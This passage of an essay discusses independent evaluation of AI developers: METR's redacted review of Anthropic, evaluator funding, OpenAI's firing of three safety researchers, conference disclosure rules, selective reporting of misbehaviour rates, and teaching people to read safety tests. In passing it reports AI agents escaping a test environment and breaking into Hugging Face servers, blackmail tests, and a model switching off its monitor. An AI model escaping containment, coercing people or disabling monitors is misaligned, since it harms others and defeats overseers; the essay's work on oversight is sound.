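Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were also commercially sensitive. The safety reason is plausible, since a company that wants AI development to slow down shouldn't publish information that would speed it up. But because the redactions also protect trade secrets, an outsider cannot tell which reason Anthropic had for any particular cut. METR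 wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) answered "No". METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thought an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and noted that Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR at any time.

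The published reviews partly address the concern that evaluators will only try to please the companies they review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published that. METR had also secured the right to disclose redactions, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

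Gyges was right about power, though, because METR has no authority over Anthropic. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and making models more capable, and METR could only report this. The Carnegie Institution could act on its outside review of the Eugenics Record Office by closing the office.

Such reviews would be stronger if the company and the evaluator fixed the scope beforehand, so that neither could drop a check alone. It would also help if a third party whom both trust with secrets, perhaps a government institute, could rule on disputed redactions. But governments have political aims of their own, as the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes showed.

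### Who should pay

An evaluator also needs funding that does not come from the company it evaluates. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts the principle and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. But METR's experience shows that an evaluator with independent funding can still depend on the company for access.

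The Human Genome Project's ethics programme had guaranteed funding, but Dolan, Lee and Cho question whether a programme paid for out of the science funder's own budget can produce policy in the public interest. A similar programme for AI could collect a levy from the largest AI companies and have a separate board award the grants.

Separate grants might still go to the companies' preferred questions. According to *Whose Safety?*, the companies' published safety frameworks influence which tests researchers build, and those tests influence which research can get funded and published. This worry about capture is better defined than the claim that the field descends from eugenics, and researchers could test it by comparing the topics in the frameworks with those of funded projects. A board could reserve some money for questions that no company has asked.

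### When staff talk to reviewers

Reviewers depend on employees willing to talk to them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. In October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

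ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers said in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

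The public evidence doesn't settle this. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. Pesta sued Cleveland State University after it fired him, and the court records let outsiders judge the university's reasons, but OpenAI has released nothing comparable.

Whoever is right, other employees may now say less to evaluators, as the three researchers feared. On 22 October METR reported on a test of how well OpenAI monitors its own agents. But according to Bot Mutiny, the test covered the monitoring system as it was in July or earlier, so it can't show how freely staff have spoken to evaluators since the dismissals.

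Companies hold some secrets that others could use to cause harm, so they can't let each employee decide alone what to disclose. Before a review starts, they could agree with the evaluator on written disclosure rules and name someone who can quickly answer employees' questions about them. They could also agree to show the evaluator their evidence for dismissing anyone it had interviewed. Such rules would have helped geneticists little, because their critics could usually read the published papers without an employee's permission.

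### What NeurIPS asked of its authors

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to state the broader impact of their work, including possible harm. The organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of this statement. Researchers submitting theoretical papers could write that they foresaw no consequences for society.

The NeurIPS requirement made thousands of researchers consider a question that many had never had to answer in a paper. But they wrote their statements after finishing the research, when it was too late to change its design, and they risked little by being vague. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist, in which possible harm to society was one item among many on data, methods and reproducibility. Later conferences kept versions of the checklist.

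*Automating Ambiguity* suggests why such a requirement has limited effect. Reviewers and funders of AI research reward novelty, accuracy and performance, so an author gains little by describing harm well. Much of the research on AI risk also falls outside conference rules because companies publish it on their own websites.

A broad power to reject papers that might cause harm, like the one in the *Nature Human Behaviour* guidance, would be the opposite mistake, because a company could use it against unwelcome findings. The Hastings Center's *New Report Makes Recommendations on Controversial Genetics Research* summarises a more useful model from genetics, a narrower standard that covers only specified kinds of study.

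An AI counterpart could require anyone who reports how often a model misbehaves to state how many scenarios they tried, how many they left out, and what the model did in a comparison without the pressure. This information would help answer complaints like David Sacks's about the blackmail tests.

The number of scenarios tried matters because some will show high rates of misbehaviour by chance. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs in every scenario, and testers run each of 200 scenarios 20 times. Each scenario will produce one case on average, but has about a 1.6 per cent chance of producing four or more. About three of the 200 will therefore show a rate of 20 per cent or higher by luck. Testers who published only those three would exaggerate the rate at least fourfold. They can avoid this by rerunning the scenarios they select and counting only the new runs.

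The rule would discourage very little honest research, since testers already have these numbers. Companies would need to adopt it for their own publications, and outside evaluators could make it a condition of their reviews.

### Speaking together without a society

AI researchers have issued several collective statements without a professional society to organise them. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, circulated by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was easy to quote, and newspapers around the world reported it. But the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so sceptics could call it marketing. Because the statement only addressed the importance of the risk, researchers also can't use it to correct someone who misreports a particular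 test.

The Future of Life Institute had already borrowed directly from genetics in 2017, when it published principles for AI named after Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) uses the history of biotechnology to criticise these principles. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes from that history and others that "self-policing by technical experts is never enough". If researchers commit themselves to something by signing a statement, somebody else has to be able to hold them to it.

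The letter against Nicholas Wade suggests a more modest use, in which scientists object only to misuse of their own results. When a politician or an advertiser misuses the results of an AI test, the people who ran it could reply within days, in the same outlet, with one sentence explaining the faulty inference. But employees can seldom correct their own company's advertising in public. Outside evaluators are freer to do so, and they can also address people in power directly, as METR's president, Chris Painter, did in September 2026 when he gave the US Senate written testimony on incidents with AI agents.

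### Teaching people to read a test

Lessons on human variation have the best evidence of anything geneticists have tried, though their effects were modest. The closest AI counterpart would be a lesson on how to interpret safety test results. No comparable trial seems to have tested whether such lessons change what people conclude from AI findings.

A one-hour lesson could use the sample note on Model A. Students would guess how often the model switches off its monitor in ordinary use, then learn how the testers built the conflict and revise their guess. They could then read about a second model that never touched the monitor, but whose output often mentioned that it was in a test, and discuss whether it was safer than Model A. A trial could randomly assign students to this lesson or another, and months later show all of them a misleading headline about a different test.

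Human variation is easier to teach than AI in one respect, because its basic figures hardly change. Companies replace their AI models within months, so a lesson built around one model's score would soon be out of date. Teachers would do better to focus on comparisons and rates, which will still apply to later models.

Journalists and legislators' staff are probably the best people to teach first. Lessons like Donovan's change few minds at a time, so they would be slow to reach a whole population. A few hundred reporters and aides would be far fewer people to teach, and each of them explains AI to many others. But they might respond differently from schoolchildren, particularly if their employers already have a position on AI.

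It also matters who writes the course, because companies and campaign groups both have an interest in what people conclude from these tests and could use it to spread their own views. A mixed group like the Hastings Center's, including both critics of the tests and people who run them, could write it. Companies could supply information but would not approve the text.
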